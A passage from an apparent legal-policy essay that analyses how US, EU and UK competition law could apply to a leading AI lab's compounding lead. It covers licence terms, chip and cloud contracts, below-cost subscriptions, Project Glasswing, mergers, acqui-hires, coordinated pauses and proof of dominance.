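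In the United States a court would probably apply the rule of reason, weighing a restriction's harm to competition against its benefits. The lab would argue that because it could refuse to sell at all, it may sell with conditions. American courts have not accepted that argument in full. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Microsoft's claim that it could license Windows on whatever terms it liked, reasoning that owners can be liable for how they use their property, and held several of the licence terms unlawful. A lab may therefore run more risk by attaching a restriction to a model than by withholding the model.

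A narrow ban on distillation would probably survive a competition law challenge, because it protects an expensive investment from copying and leaves rivals free to train on everything else. A ban on research use would be more vulnerable if the follower could show it had no comparable model to use.

Followers might also raise copyright misuse as a defence. In Lasercomb (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its licence had forbidden customers to develop rival software for 99 years. The judges said that such misuse need not amount to an antitrust violation. However, the defence works only against a copyright claim, and a lab that objects to distillation is more likely to sue for breach of contract or close the follower's account.

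A dominant lab would face more legal risk in Europe. In Slovak Telekom (2021), the Court of Justice held that Bronner's strict conditions do not protect a firm that grants access on unfair terms. The Commission's new guidelines also treat access restrictions separately from refusals to supply (Bernitsas, *European Commission Adopts Its First Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuse Of Dominance*, 2026). The lab could still defend the terms as efficient, but it would have to show a verifiable gain that consumers share, that the restriction is indispensable to that gain, and that effective competition survives. A ban on copying answers in bulk might meet this test, but a ban on benchmarking would be harder to defend because it seems indispensable only for avoiding comparison.

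EU copyright law also limits what a software licence can forbid. In SAS Institute (2012), the Court of Justice held that a licensee may observe and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, whatever the licence says. But that right belongs to someone with a copy of the program, which a customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't have.

### Exclusive contracts for chips and computing power

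A leader that bought most of the available computing power could slow every follower. The law is more lenient about buying for one's own use than about forbidding a supplier to serve others, and Alcoa faced legal challenges over both. In its early years, the company made power companies promise not to sell electricity to anyone else for making aluminium, and a 1912 court order banned several of these promises. In the later case, the government accused Alcoa of buying more bauxite and water power than it needed, in order to deprive its rivals of them, but the charge failed for lack of proof.

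American courts judge exclusive contracts mainly by the share of the market they close to competitors and by how long they last. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court put the usual minimum share at roughly 40 or 50 per cent for claims about agreements, and said that a monopolist could be liable for somewhat less. Slawson puts the 2023 cloud market shares at 32 per cent for Amazon, 23 for Microsoft and 10 for Google. Exclusive deals with both Amazon and Microsoft would have exceeded the minimum, while a deal with Google alone would have fallen far short. The Clayton Act's ban on exclusive dealing covers goods such as chips but not services such as rented computing, so a challenge to a cloud contract would rest on the Sherman Act.

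A claim that a lab broke the law by outbidding everyone for chips would face a different, harder test. In Weyerhaeuser (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of driving up the price of logs to ruin it. The Supreme Court required the sawmill to prove that the high bids had led the larger company to sell its timber at a loss, and that the company was likely to recover the money later.

Slawson thought that exclusive buying by a lab was not yet a significant risk, because most labs either lacked the buying power to dictate terms or belonged to technology companies with their own computing. Labs buy far more now. In early 2026 OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on computing by 2030 and planning 4.5 gigawatts of capacity with Oracle, according to reports summarised by the news aggregator Particle News. These are promises to buy large amounts, which are lawful unless the contract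 also keeps the supplier from serving others. Clubic relays a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If a lab can rent that much from a direct competitor, exclusive contracts have not closed the market.

Some labs' parent companies sell computing to rival labs, so they could harm competition by restricting supply. Slawson considers a cloud company that cuts off competing AI firms and moves the capacity to its own AI work. The AI firms would clearly win if the company left the capacity idle, and the company would clearly win if its own models improved a lot. He thinks most real cases would fall in between, with small improvements and an unclear motive, and that the defendant would usually win them under the Facebook test. Automated research makes the defence even easier, because the company's agents always have another experiment to run, and an enforcer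 would need its internal records to argue otherwise.

The European guidelines presume that exclusive dealing by a dominant firm distorts competition, but the firm can rebut this with evidence. Most of the case law concerns dominant sellers that tie up customers, so it would need some adaptation to apply to a lab as a buyer. A leading lab that signed contracts closing off half the supply of advanced chips would probably lose a case in both the United States and Europe. Of the acts considered here, this would be the easiest for an enforcer to explain to a judge.

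### Subscriptions sold below cost

Labs sell subscriptions at a flat monthly price, so a heavy user can cost more to serve than they pay. A well-funded leader might deliberately sell at a loss until its rivals ran out of money, a strategy called predatory pricing.

Under Brooke Group (1993), a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing in the United States must prove that the seller's prices were below its costs and that it had a dangerous probability of recouping its losses through higher prices later. The Supreme Court wanted to avoid punishing low prices, which are usually good for customers. Few plaintiffs have succeeded since.

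European law is stricter. AKZO (1991) concerned a chemicals group that cut its prices to punish a small British company for entering one of its markets. The Court of Justice held that prices below average variable cost, which counts only the costs that rise with output, are abusive. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. France Télécom (2009) established that the authority need not prove that the company could recoup its losses. That case involved broadband subscriptions sold at a loss to win customers in a young market, a product similar to an AI subscription.

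For a lab, much depends on how training costs are classified. Suppose a subscription costs $100 a month, answering the subscriber's requests costs $80, and the subscriber's share of training costs is $50. The price covers variable cost but not total cost, so many American courts would reject the claim, while a European authority would look for evidence of a plan to eliminate competitors. If heavier use raised the cost of answering requests to $120, the price would be abusive in Europe unless the lab could justify it, while an American plaintiff would still have to prove recoupment. A lab that trains a new model every few months might struggle to describe training as a one-off investment, and an authority could argue that at least some of it is a cost of staying in business.

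Public figures are not enough to establish whether OpenAI's prices are below variable cost. According to Particle News, The Information reported that OpenAI's margin fell to 33 per cent in 2025 as the cost of running its models quadrupled. If that is a margin over running costs, OpenAI spent about $67 to serve every $100 of sales, which would defeat a claim that its prices were below variable cost overall. However, an individual product could still be sold at a loss, and the answer may change if the cost of serving free users counts.

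A compounding lead could help a plaintiff in a predatory pricing case show recoupment, meaning that the lab could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. A lab that lost money on subscriptions would have trouble raising prices while open-weight models hold them down, but higher prices would become plausible if the leader's advantage lasted. However, subscriptions use the same chips as research, so a lab that subsidised millions of users would use computing power that its agents could have used to extend the lead. A leader confident in its research would therefore have a reason not to try predatory pricing.

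### Giving a strong model only to chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair their systems first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase among the launch partners.

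Madhavi Singh argues in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project could break section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements. She objects that some of the world's most powerful companies were privately exchanging technical information, which could lead them to align their conduct in the market. She also sees a possible concerted refusal to deal, in which firms jointly deny a competitor something it needs. Google could secure its browser while smaller browser makers waited, and the security firm CrowdStrike had a tool that its smaller rivals lacked. OpenAI and Meta were not members, and the criteria for choosing members were unclear. Singh also notes that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, and that little harm followed its release.

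Singh's strongest suggestion, that the refusal could be unlawful without any inquiry into its effects, seems doubtful. In NYNEX v. Discon (1998), the Supreme Court limited that automatic rule to agreements among direct competitors. Anthropic chose whom to supply, and nothing in Singh's account shows that the partners agreed among themselves to keep others out. A court would more likely apply the rule of reason and consider the security justification.

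That justification is serious. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The number is the company's own, but such a result would be odd if the danger were only marketing. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, so releasing it to everyone on the same day would have given them a chance to exploit those flaws before defenders repaired them. Anthropic also loosened the restrictions. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that Anthropic let partners share findings with outside security teams, regulators and the public, which makes the objection about private information much weaker. In June the company added about 150 organisations and promised models of the same class to all customers within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands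 Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026).

Singh wants Anthropic to seek a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. She does not ask for a ban. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the pandemic. In a review, it could consider how long the exclusivity should last and whether partners were using the model to improve their own products. This is a sensible answer to a safety claim that outsiders cannot verify, and it would be a small burden on Anthropic.

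A European authority would first have to establish dominance. If it did, an excluded security firm might rely on Android Auto, since Anthropic could no longer say that it had built the model only for itself. The Court accepted in that judgment that security can justify a refusal, but it was writing about threats to the platform itself. Anthropic feared attacks on other people's software, which the general defence of objective necessity could cover. That defence would weaken if access stayed restricted long after partners had made their repairs, or if a lab let favoured companies use the model for research while shutting out their rivals.

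Glasswing probably did little for Anthropic's lead. Partners could use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and the companies that lost out were mostly the partners' competitors. A lab extends its lead by letting its own staff use a model without limit, and Anthropic was doing that before the first partner had access.

### How much of the lead these acts would explain

Suppose a leader is twelve months ahead of the next lab, and an enforcer proves that exclusive computing contracts and restrictive licence terms delayed that lab by two months. Even if an order fully reversed that delay, the leader would still be ten months ahead because of its own research.

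An enforcer could win a case against a leading lab even if the illegal conduct accounted for little of its lead. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court did not require proof that Microsoft would have lost its monopoly if it had behaved lawfully. The conduct only had to reasonably appear capable of contributing significantly to keeping the monopoly, because nobody can reconstruct the market that would have existed without that conduct. Europe's test of whether conduct is capable of harming competition is about as easy for enforcers to meet. A lab that lost such a case could comply with the order and still keep nearly all of its lead. To break the company up, an enforcer would have to show a closer causal link between the conduct and the company's market power.

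The two months might matter more than they seem. If AI research has become self-sustaining, early delays compound, and a contract that looked trivial when the lab signed it could account for a large gap between leader and follower some years later. To prove that it did, an enforcer would need to model how research productivity responds to capability, a relationship that Cunningham and colleagues could only approximate. The leader's economists could use a slightly lower value in the model and show that the follower would have been left behind anyway.

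## What can the rules on mergers and agreements do about a lead that was not bought?

Merger control avoids this argument about causes, but it applies only when there is a deal to review. Officials ask what the deal is likely to do to competition, so nobody has to work out how much of an existing lead came from unlawful acts.

### What counts as a merger

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act bans buying another company's shares or assets when the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government only has to show that harm is likely. Companies planning a deal worth more than roughly $130 million must usually notify the Justice Department and the FTC, then wait 30 days before closing. If officials demand more documents, the review can last most of a year.

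The EU Merger Regulation applies when large companies merge or one gains lasting control of another. The Commission can prohibit a deal that would significantly impede effective competition. In Britain, the CMA can review a deal if two businesses "cease to be distinct" and the deal meets a threshold for turnover or share of supply. The British test covers looser ties than the European one, because it requires only "material influence" over another business's policy.

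All three tests require a transaction between two businesses. A lab whose agents improve its own model has acquired nothing from anyone, so it has nothing to notify, however far ahead it gets. Even its chip orders will rarely need to be notified, since the American rules exempt goods bought in the ordinary course of business.

A leader that tried to buy a close follower would face serious legal difficulty. In 2026 a federal court blocked Henkel, which makes Loctite, from buying the rival adhesive Liquid Nails for $725 million. According to Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026), the court presumed the deal unlawful; the FTC had put the combined share above 80 per cent of the market. The judge also relied heavily on internal documents in which each firm named the other as its top competitor. Labs that track one another's benchmark scores probably have similar documents.

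### Cloud companies' stakes in labs

Most deals in AI are more complicated than one lab buying another. Labs' revenue doesn't cover the money and computing power they need, and the big cloud companies have supplied both in return for a stake. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion and in return received rights to a share of revenue or equity, some rights of consultation and control, and access to confidential technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff worried that other labs might struggle to get computing power and that the labs in the partnerships would find it hard to switch cloud suppliers, but they did not conclude that any of the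 deals was unlawful.

The CMA looked at five AI deals in 2024 and 2025 and blocked none. It decided that Microsoft's small investment in the French lab Mistral gave it no material influence, and reached the same view of Google's stake in Anthropic. Amazon's stake in Anthropic did not meet the size tests for review. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complains that in the Mistral case the agency "simply threw in the towel". That seems harsh, since Microsoft had invested only about €15 million. The OpenAI decision is more open to criticism. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to examine. By then the 2019 investment was long past the four months that British law normally allows for reviewing a completed deal.

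American law has no such deadline. Between 1917 and 1919 du Pont bought 23 per cent of General Motors. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that the purchase broke section 7, because the stake had helped du Pont become GM's main supplier of paint and fabrics. The Court judged the stake by the threat it posed when the government sued. A cloud company that owns a large part of a lab and also sells it computing is in much the same position, so a stake that looked harmless when the lab was small could become unlawful after the lab's lead had compounded.

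Section 7 also covers an investor with holdings in several rivals, unless it bought them solely as an investment. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* notes that Nvidia backs both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an investor gains less when one lab beats the other, and it may learn the plans of both. A court order to sell would end the investor's influence, but the leading lab would keep its models, staff and computing contracts. Strict rules on stakes might even lengthen the lead, because a leader can pay for more of its research out of revenue than a follower can.

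### Hiring the team instead of buying the company

In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection remained a separate company, but the CMA still treated the deal as a merger, reasoning that the team and its know-how together amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Seven EU countries also asked the European Commission to review the deal, but withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that the Commission could not take referrals from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves.

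American officials may not hear about such deals in advance, because the notification rules treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets but not a non-exclusive one, and hiring a company's engineers does not count as a purchase. Section 7 applies whether or not the companies had to notify, so the agencies can investigate afterwards, as they have with Nvidia and the chip start-up Groq. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers and chief executive, in a deal that Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* puts at $20 billion. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators also explored whether, after the deal, Nvidia had offered more AI chips to customers who also bought Groq processors.

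A leader that hired away a follower's best researchers in this way would gain their ideas and set the follower back. It is unclear how much that matters as research becomes automated. Agents can replace some of the lost programming, but losing the researchers' good judgement about what to work on may harm the follower most.

### Buying what rivals depend on

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Open-weight models are one of the main ways followers catch up with the leading lab. Nvidia is not that leader, but it already sells most of the chips these models run on. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution ...", according to NDTV. If Nvidia favoured models tuned to its own chips, labs using Google's or AMD's would be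 worse off. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies. The department's questions may not lead to a lawsuit. The deal was still pending in mid-November, and the companies expected to close it in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*.

SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor went through much faster. SpaceX formally announced the deal in June 2026, and SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reported on 13 August that the regulatory steps were finished. The deal took effect the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An in-depth American investigation normally takes much longer than two months, so officials probably let the waiting period expire without one.

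Regulators had reason to question SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. Cursor had relied heavily on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Associated Press, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026), and SpaceX could steer users towards its own Grok models. But xAI was behind the leading labs and had few business customers. The purchase gave it a popular product and gave Cursor access to SpaceX's chips, so blocking it would have protected the leading labs.

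### Small purchases by a dominant firm

Some acquisitions are too small to require notification. In 2016 TDF, which dominated television transmission in France, bought a smaller rival, Itas, in a deal below every notification threshold. Another rival, Towercast, complained. In *Towercast* (2023) the Court of Justice held that national authorities and courts may treat such a purchase as an abuse of dominance under Article 102, even after it has closed. The buyer must already be dominant, and strengthening its position is not enough. The purchase must impede competition so substantially that the only firms left are ones whose behaviour depends on the dominant firm.

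The authorities in France, Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands have recently examined small deals on this basis, according to Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026). They may need to do so more often, because France raised its notification thresholds in September 2026, which will take an estimated 20 to 30 per cent of previously notifiable deals out of review.

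The authority has an easier test to meet when companies do notify a deal. In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, the hotel website, from buying a flight-booking company. The National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) reports that the deal would have added less than 1 per cent to Booking's share, and that the court accepted that entrenching a dominant position was reason enough to prohibit it. If a dominant lab wanted to buy the best supplier of practice environments for reinforcement learning, for example, the Commission could similarly argue that the purchase would make the lab's lead harder to close, even if the supplier had no share of the market for AI models.

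### Whether merger control would be the last tool left

Crane's prediction that merger control will outlast the rest of competition law looks reasonable. Authorities can block a deal without finding misconduct, and the European courts keep widening the range of deals that authorities can block. But enforcers have to be willing to use the power. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Kevin Frazier argue in *ProMarket* that American regulators have been too passive about AI acquisitions. They fear a repeat of social media, where a few large companies bought up young competitors. Some states have been more active. In 2026, after the Justice Department had closed its review of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros., twelve states sued to block the deal and obtained a settlement.

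The larger limit of merger control is that it applies only when a firm wants to buy something. Companies often acquire start-ups because building the same thing themselves would take too long. If a leader's agents could rebuild a start-up's product in a few weeks, the leader would have less reason to make an offer. Merger control would then be less useful at the stage when a compounding lead was strongest. It can usefully stop a leader from adding to its lead through acquisitions, but it doesn't affect the part of the lead that the firm built itself.

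It can also protect the leader, because the same rules apply to followers that want to combine against it.

### Followers that join forces

The closest American precedent is a proposed merger between two baby food makers. Around 2000 Gerber had 65 per cent of the market, Heinz about 17 and Beech-Nut about 15. Heinz wanted to buy Beech-Nut and argued that the two could challenge Gerber only by combining. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped the merger. It presumed harm because the number of competitors would fall from three to two, and it wanted proof of extraordinary efficiencies that the companies could not achieve separately. Heinz had said it needed Beech-Nut's better recipes, but the judges asked why it could not improve its own with the money it would spend on the purchase.

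Two labs trailing the leader would face the same question but have a better answer, because Gerber's lead was stable, whereas a compounding lead grows while the followers try to improve on their own. Combining their research would help, though perhaps only once. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort grows roughly threefold a year, which means a lab doubles its effort in about seven and a half months. Two equal followers that merged would therefore gain about that much ordinary growth, assuming that their teams and chips combined without waste. That might cancel a short lead, but it would do little against a leader whose effort kept growing faster than theirs.

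A judge could also reply that the followers can pool their research without merging. American law makes this fairly easy. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, so they cannot condemn one without looking at its effects. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who later sues them successfully can recover only actual losses, instead of the triple damages usual in antitrust. These protections do not cover agreements to share prices and sales figures, or to restrict what the partners research outside the venture, unless the project reasonably requires them.

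Until December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them, followers could also rely on guidelines the agencies had issued in 2000. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent research efforts could match it. With five labs near the frontier, two could have pooled their work within that limit, but three could not. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to write new guidelines, and in mid-November competition lawyers were still asking for guidance. In the EU, a 2023 regulation exempts joint research between competitors with a combined share of up to 25 per cent, provided that every partner has full access to the results.

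Followers have pooled research before. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers set up Sematech, with about $100 million a year of government money, to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimated that members together cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. The cut is consistent with members no longer duplicating each other's work, but it also means that pooling did not simply add to their effort. Sematech worked mostly on manufacturing methods, which left members free to compete on the chips themselves. Better training methods are most of what an AI lab has to sell, so labs that pooled them would have less to compete over. Pooling might also reduce the number of different research approaches that labs try.

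### An agreement to slow down

A slowdown is the one agreement between labs that would act directly on the leader's research. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every lab stopped at once, the leader would stay just as far ahead, but if only labs above a certain level of capability had to stop, the gap would shrink because followers could continue until they reached that level.

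Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, favours a coordinated pause, but in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* he thinks Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against one. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a coordinated pause is an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

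The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which then pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have met set safety thresholds. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the labs carries the most risk. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this version easier to defend than a contract between the labs, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. Features such as binding commitments, checks and penalties for leaving would make labs keep to a pause, but they are also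 the best evidence that an unlawful agreement exists.

His case for automatic condemnation is less certain than it sounds. The rule he quotes on output limits comes from a 1984 Supreme Court decision about televised college football, but the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints. AI labs would find it hard to make the same argument, since they can plainly produce AI without agreeing on anything. An agreement to slow research can also attract the government's attention even if it does not reduce sales. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back competition in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

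An agreement to pause might be illegal even if it escapes the per se rule. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good. Felstead allows that a court might be more willing to accept a monitored pause, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall on outsiders. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test this.

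European law is no more permissive. Article 101, the EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements, includes limits on "technical development" in its list of prohibited conduct, as does Article 102. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The labs would have a better motive than the carmakers did, but they would need to prove that their agreement had benefits that consumers would share and that nothing less restrictive would achieve.

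### Whether the labs should get an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly called for a narrower waiver for joint work on safety measures. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for the safety talks it has been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

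The bill that has come furthest, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, but it would not permit a slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report from mid-September that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" the exemption earlier in the year, which leaves its standing in doubt. On 1 December Congress was still negotiating the final bill's contents, so the exemption was not law.

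Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) reject the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, calling it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They turn instead to how to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the big labs would be building barriers against newcomers. Smaller technology companies share the worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The worry has some force when a lead compounds, because the leader would sit on whatever body set the pace, and a pace that suited the leader could keep followers where they were.

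Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, makes a different objection, that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He is probably right about sharing threat information, since the agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

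The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, for example through the business review letters that Singh recommended for Glasswing. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all. Guidance would help labs that want to test each other's models or report incidents, but it could not make a binding pause legally safe, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

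Felstead would prefer a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross set capability thresholds. A company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors, and the Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their rivals. Felstead sees no sign of such a law coming soon. The closest proposal in Congress in late November was Representative Lori Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act, described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would require labs to disclose when AI systems build new models with little human involvement and to submit that work to audits, but none of the reported changes would make a lab stop.

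## Could an enforcer prove that the leader is dominant?

Most rules on a single firm's conduct require proof that the firm has monopoly power or dominance. To prove this about a lab, an enforcer normally defines a market, calculates the lab's share of it, and shows that rivals could not soon take that share. Courts developed these steps for firms that sell goods or services. An enforcer could fail at each step even if the lab is well ahead in research.

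### Choosing the market

Two products belong in the same market if enough buyers would switch between them. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia illustrates the usual test with pencils. If one firm made every pencil and its most profitable price were about 5 per cent above the competitive level, pencils would be a market of their own. If too many people would buy pens instead at that price, the market would have to include pens.

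An enforcer could try at least four markets against a leading lab.

| Candidate market | What it includes | What the two sides would dispute | How to count shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access for developers | Paid requests to labs' models, bought directly or through a cloud company | Open-weight models that customers run themselves | Revenue, or tokens processed |
| Chat assistants | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar products | Search engines, and office software with AI built in | Users, time spent or subscriptions |
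| Coding agents | Tools that write and test software on request | Tools that run on another lab's model, and ordinary programming software | Revenue or users |
| Frontier research capability | Labs able to build the next leading model | Labs slightly behind, and large companies with chips but no leading model | Chips, research spending or staff |

A leading lab's lawyers would argue for the widest market they could. They could draw part of their argument from *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AI is many markets rather than one, and that AI products often compete with products that contain no AI. This is persuasive for chat assistants, since people put the same questions to ChatGPT and to Google's search engine. It is less persuasive for coding agents, because a company that has reorganised its programming around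 them is unlikely to give them up over a 5 per cent price rise.

The price test is hard to run on AI products because prices have been falling so fast that a 5 per cent rise would not show up against the trend. Many people also use chat assistants for free. Courts can instead ask whether a monopolist would make the product about 5 per cent worse, but there is no agreed way to measure that.

Testing from today's price can also mislead. In 1956 the Supreme Court decided that cellophane competed with other wrapping materials because buyers switched readily among them. Economists have since noted that a monopolist raises its price until buyers start to leave, so substitutes look close even when the monopoly is real. If a lab already charged a monopoly price for its best coding model, it would have customers about to switch to a weaker one, and its lawyers could present the weaker model as an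 equal competitor.

Of the four markets, frontier research capability comes closest to the lead itself. American agencies have had a category for it since 1995, when their guidelines on licensing intellectual property described "innovation markets", later renamed research and development markets. Such a market consists of the firms with the specialised assets to do a particular kind of research. If several firms have comparable ability, the guidelines allow officials to assign them equal shares. Five labs near the frontier would then have 20 per cent each, which is far below a monopoly share. An enforcer would answer that equal shares are wrong if one lab's agents do several times as much research as anyone else's, but it would then have to prove how much research those agents do. The agencies have also used the category mainly to review mergers, where they only have to show that harm is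 likely.

### Counting an internal model

An internal model has no sales, so it adds nothing to a market share based on revenue. Judge Hand faced a similar question in Alcoa, because Alcoa sold some of its aluminium ingot and made the rest into its own products, such as sheet and cable. Other companies also sold "secondary" aluminium melted down from scrap. Alcoa's share had three possible values, depending on what the court counted.

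| What the court counts | Alcoa's share |
|---|---|
| Only the ingot Alcoa sold, against imports and scrap | about 33 per cent |
| All the ingot Alcoa made, against imports and scrap | about 64 per cent |
| All the ingot Alcoa made, against imports only | over 90 per cent |

The trial judge had chosen the first method. Hand chose the last, and wrote that 90 per cent was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful, and 33 per cent was certainly not enough. He counted the ingot that Alcoa used itself because every sheet or cable it sold reduced demand for ingot. He left out scrap because Alcoa had made most of that metal years before, knowing that some would come back to the market.

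His first argument carries over fairly well to AI. A lab that runs its research on its own model does not need to buy model access, and the resulting model competes with followers' products. Suppose the leader's models do 90 units of work, of which it sells 30 and uses 60 itself, while its followers' models together do 90 units, of which they sell 60 and use 30. The leader has a third of sales but half of all the work. In America, neither share would be enough to prove a monopoly. In Europe, half would normally be enough to presume dominance, though European authorities usually begin with open-market sales.

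Some open-weight models were trained on answers from the leading labs' models, much as scrap came from Alcoa's ingot. But a court would have less reason to leave these models out of the market than it had with scrap. Alcoa could allow for returning scrap when it decided how much to produce, whereas a lab forbids its rivals to copy and does not choose how much they copy.

Even Hand's method would miss most of what matters about an internal model. He could add the ingots Alcoa kept to the ones it sold because they were the same. But a unit of work by an internal model may be worth far more than a unit by the model on sale, and most of its value lies in products that do not exist yet.

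### Shares, prices and turnover at the top

American courts generally require a higher market share than European authorities do. The Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75 per cent of its market, according to an appeals ruling that the District Court quotes, and lower courts have generally required at least 65 or 70 per cent. In Europe, the Court of Justice has presumed dominance at 50 per cent since AKZO, unless the circumstances are exceptional, and the Commission once found British Airways dominant with just under 40 per cent.

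One AI product, ChatGPT, reaches the American level on one measure. In December 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the American chatbot market, against 9.4 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4 for Perplexity and almost 6 for Google's Gemini, according to Barnett's *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). The figures come from Statcounter, which counts the visits chatbots send to other websites. An assistant that rarely links to other sites scores low however many people use it, so a court would also want figures for users or time spent.

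ChatGPT's share is also weak evidence of a research lead, because the company easiest to call dominant in a consumer market may not be the one with a compounding lead. Anthropic had the most popular model in Stanford HAI's ratings of March 2026, but its Claude is not among the four assistants that Barnett lists.

The labs do not publish comparable sales figures for model access. Public evidence suggests that developers can switch suppliers, as Cursor could when OpenAI threatened to cut it off.

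If the leader's market share isn't decisive, an enforcer can look for direct signs of power, such as high prices or profits. Falling prices suggest the opposite, and Barnett describes OpenAI as a company that loses money and has not yet found a viable business model. Even large profits are weak evidence. When the FTC cited Meta's, Boasberg replied that good management or a risky investment that paid off could explain them just as well.

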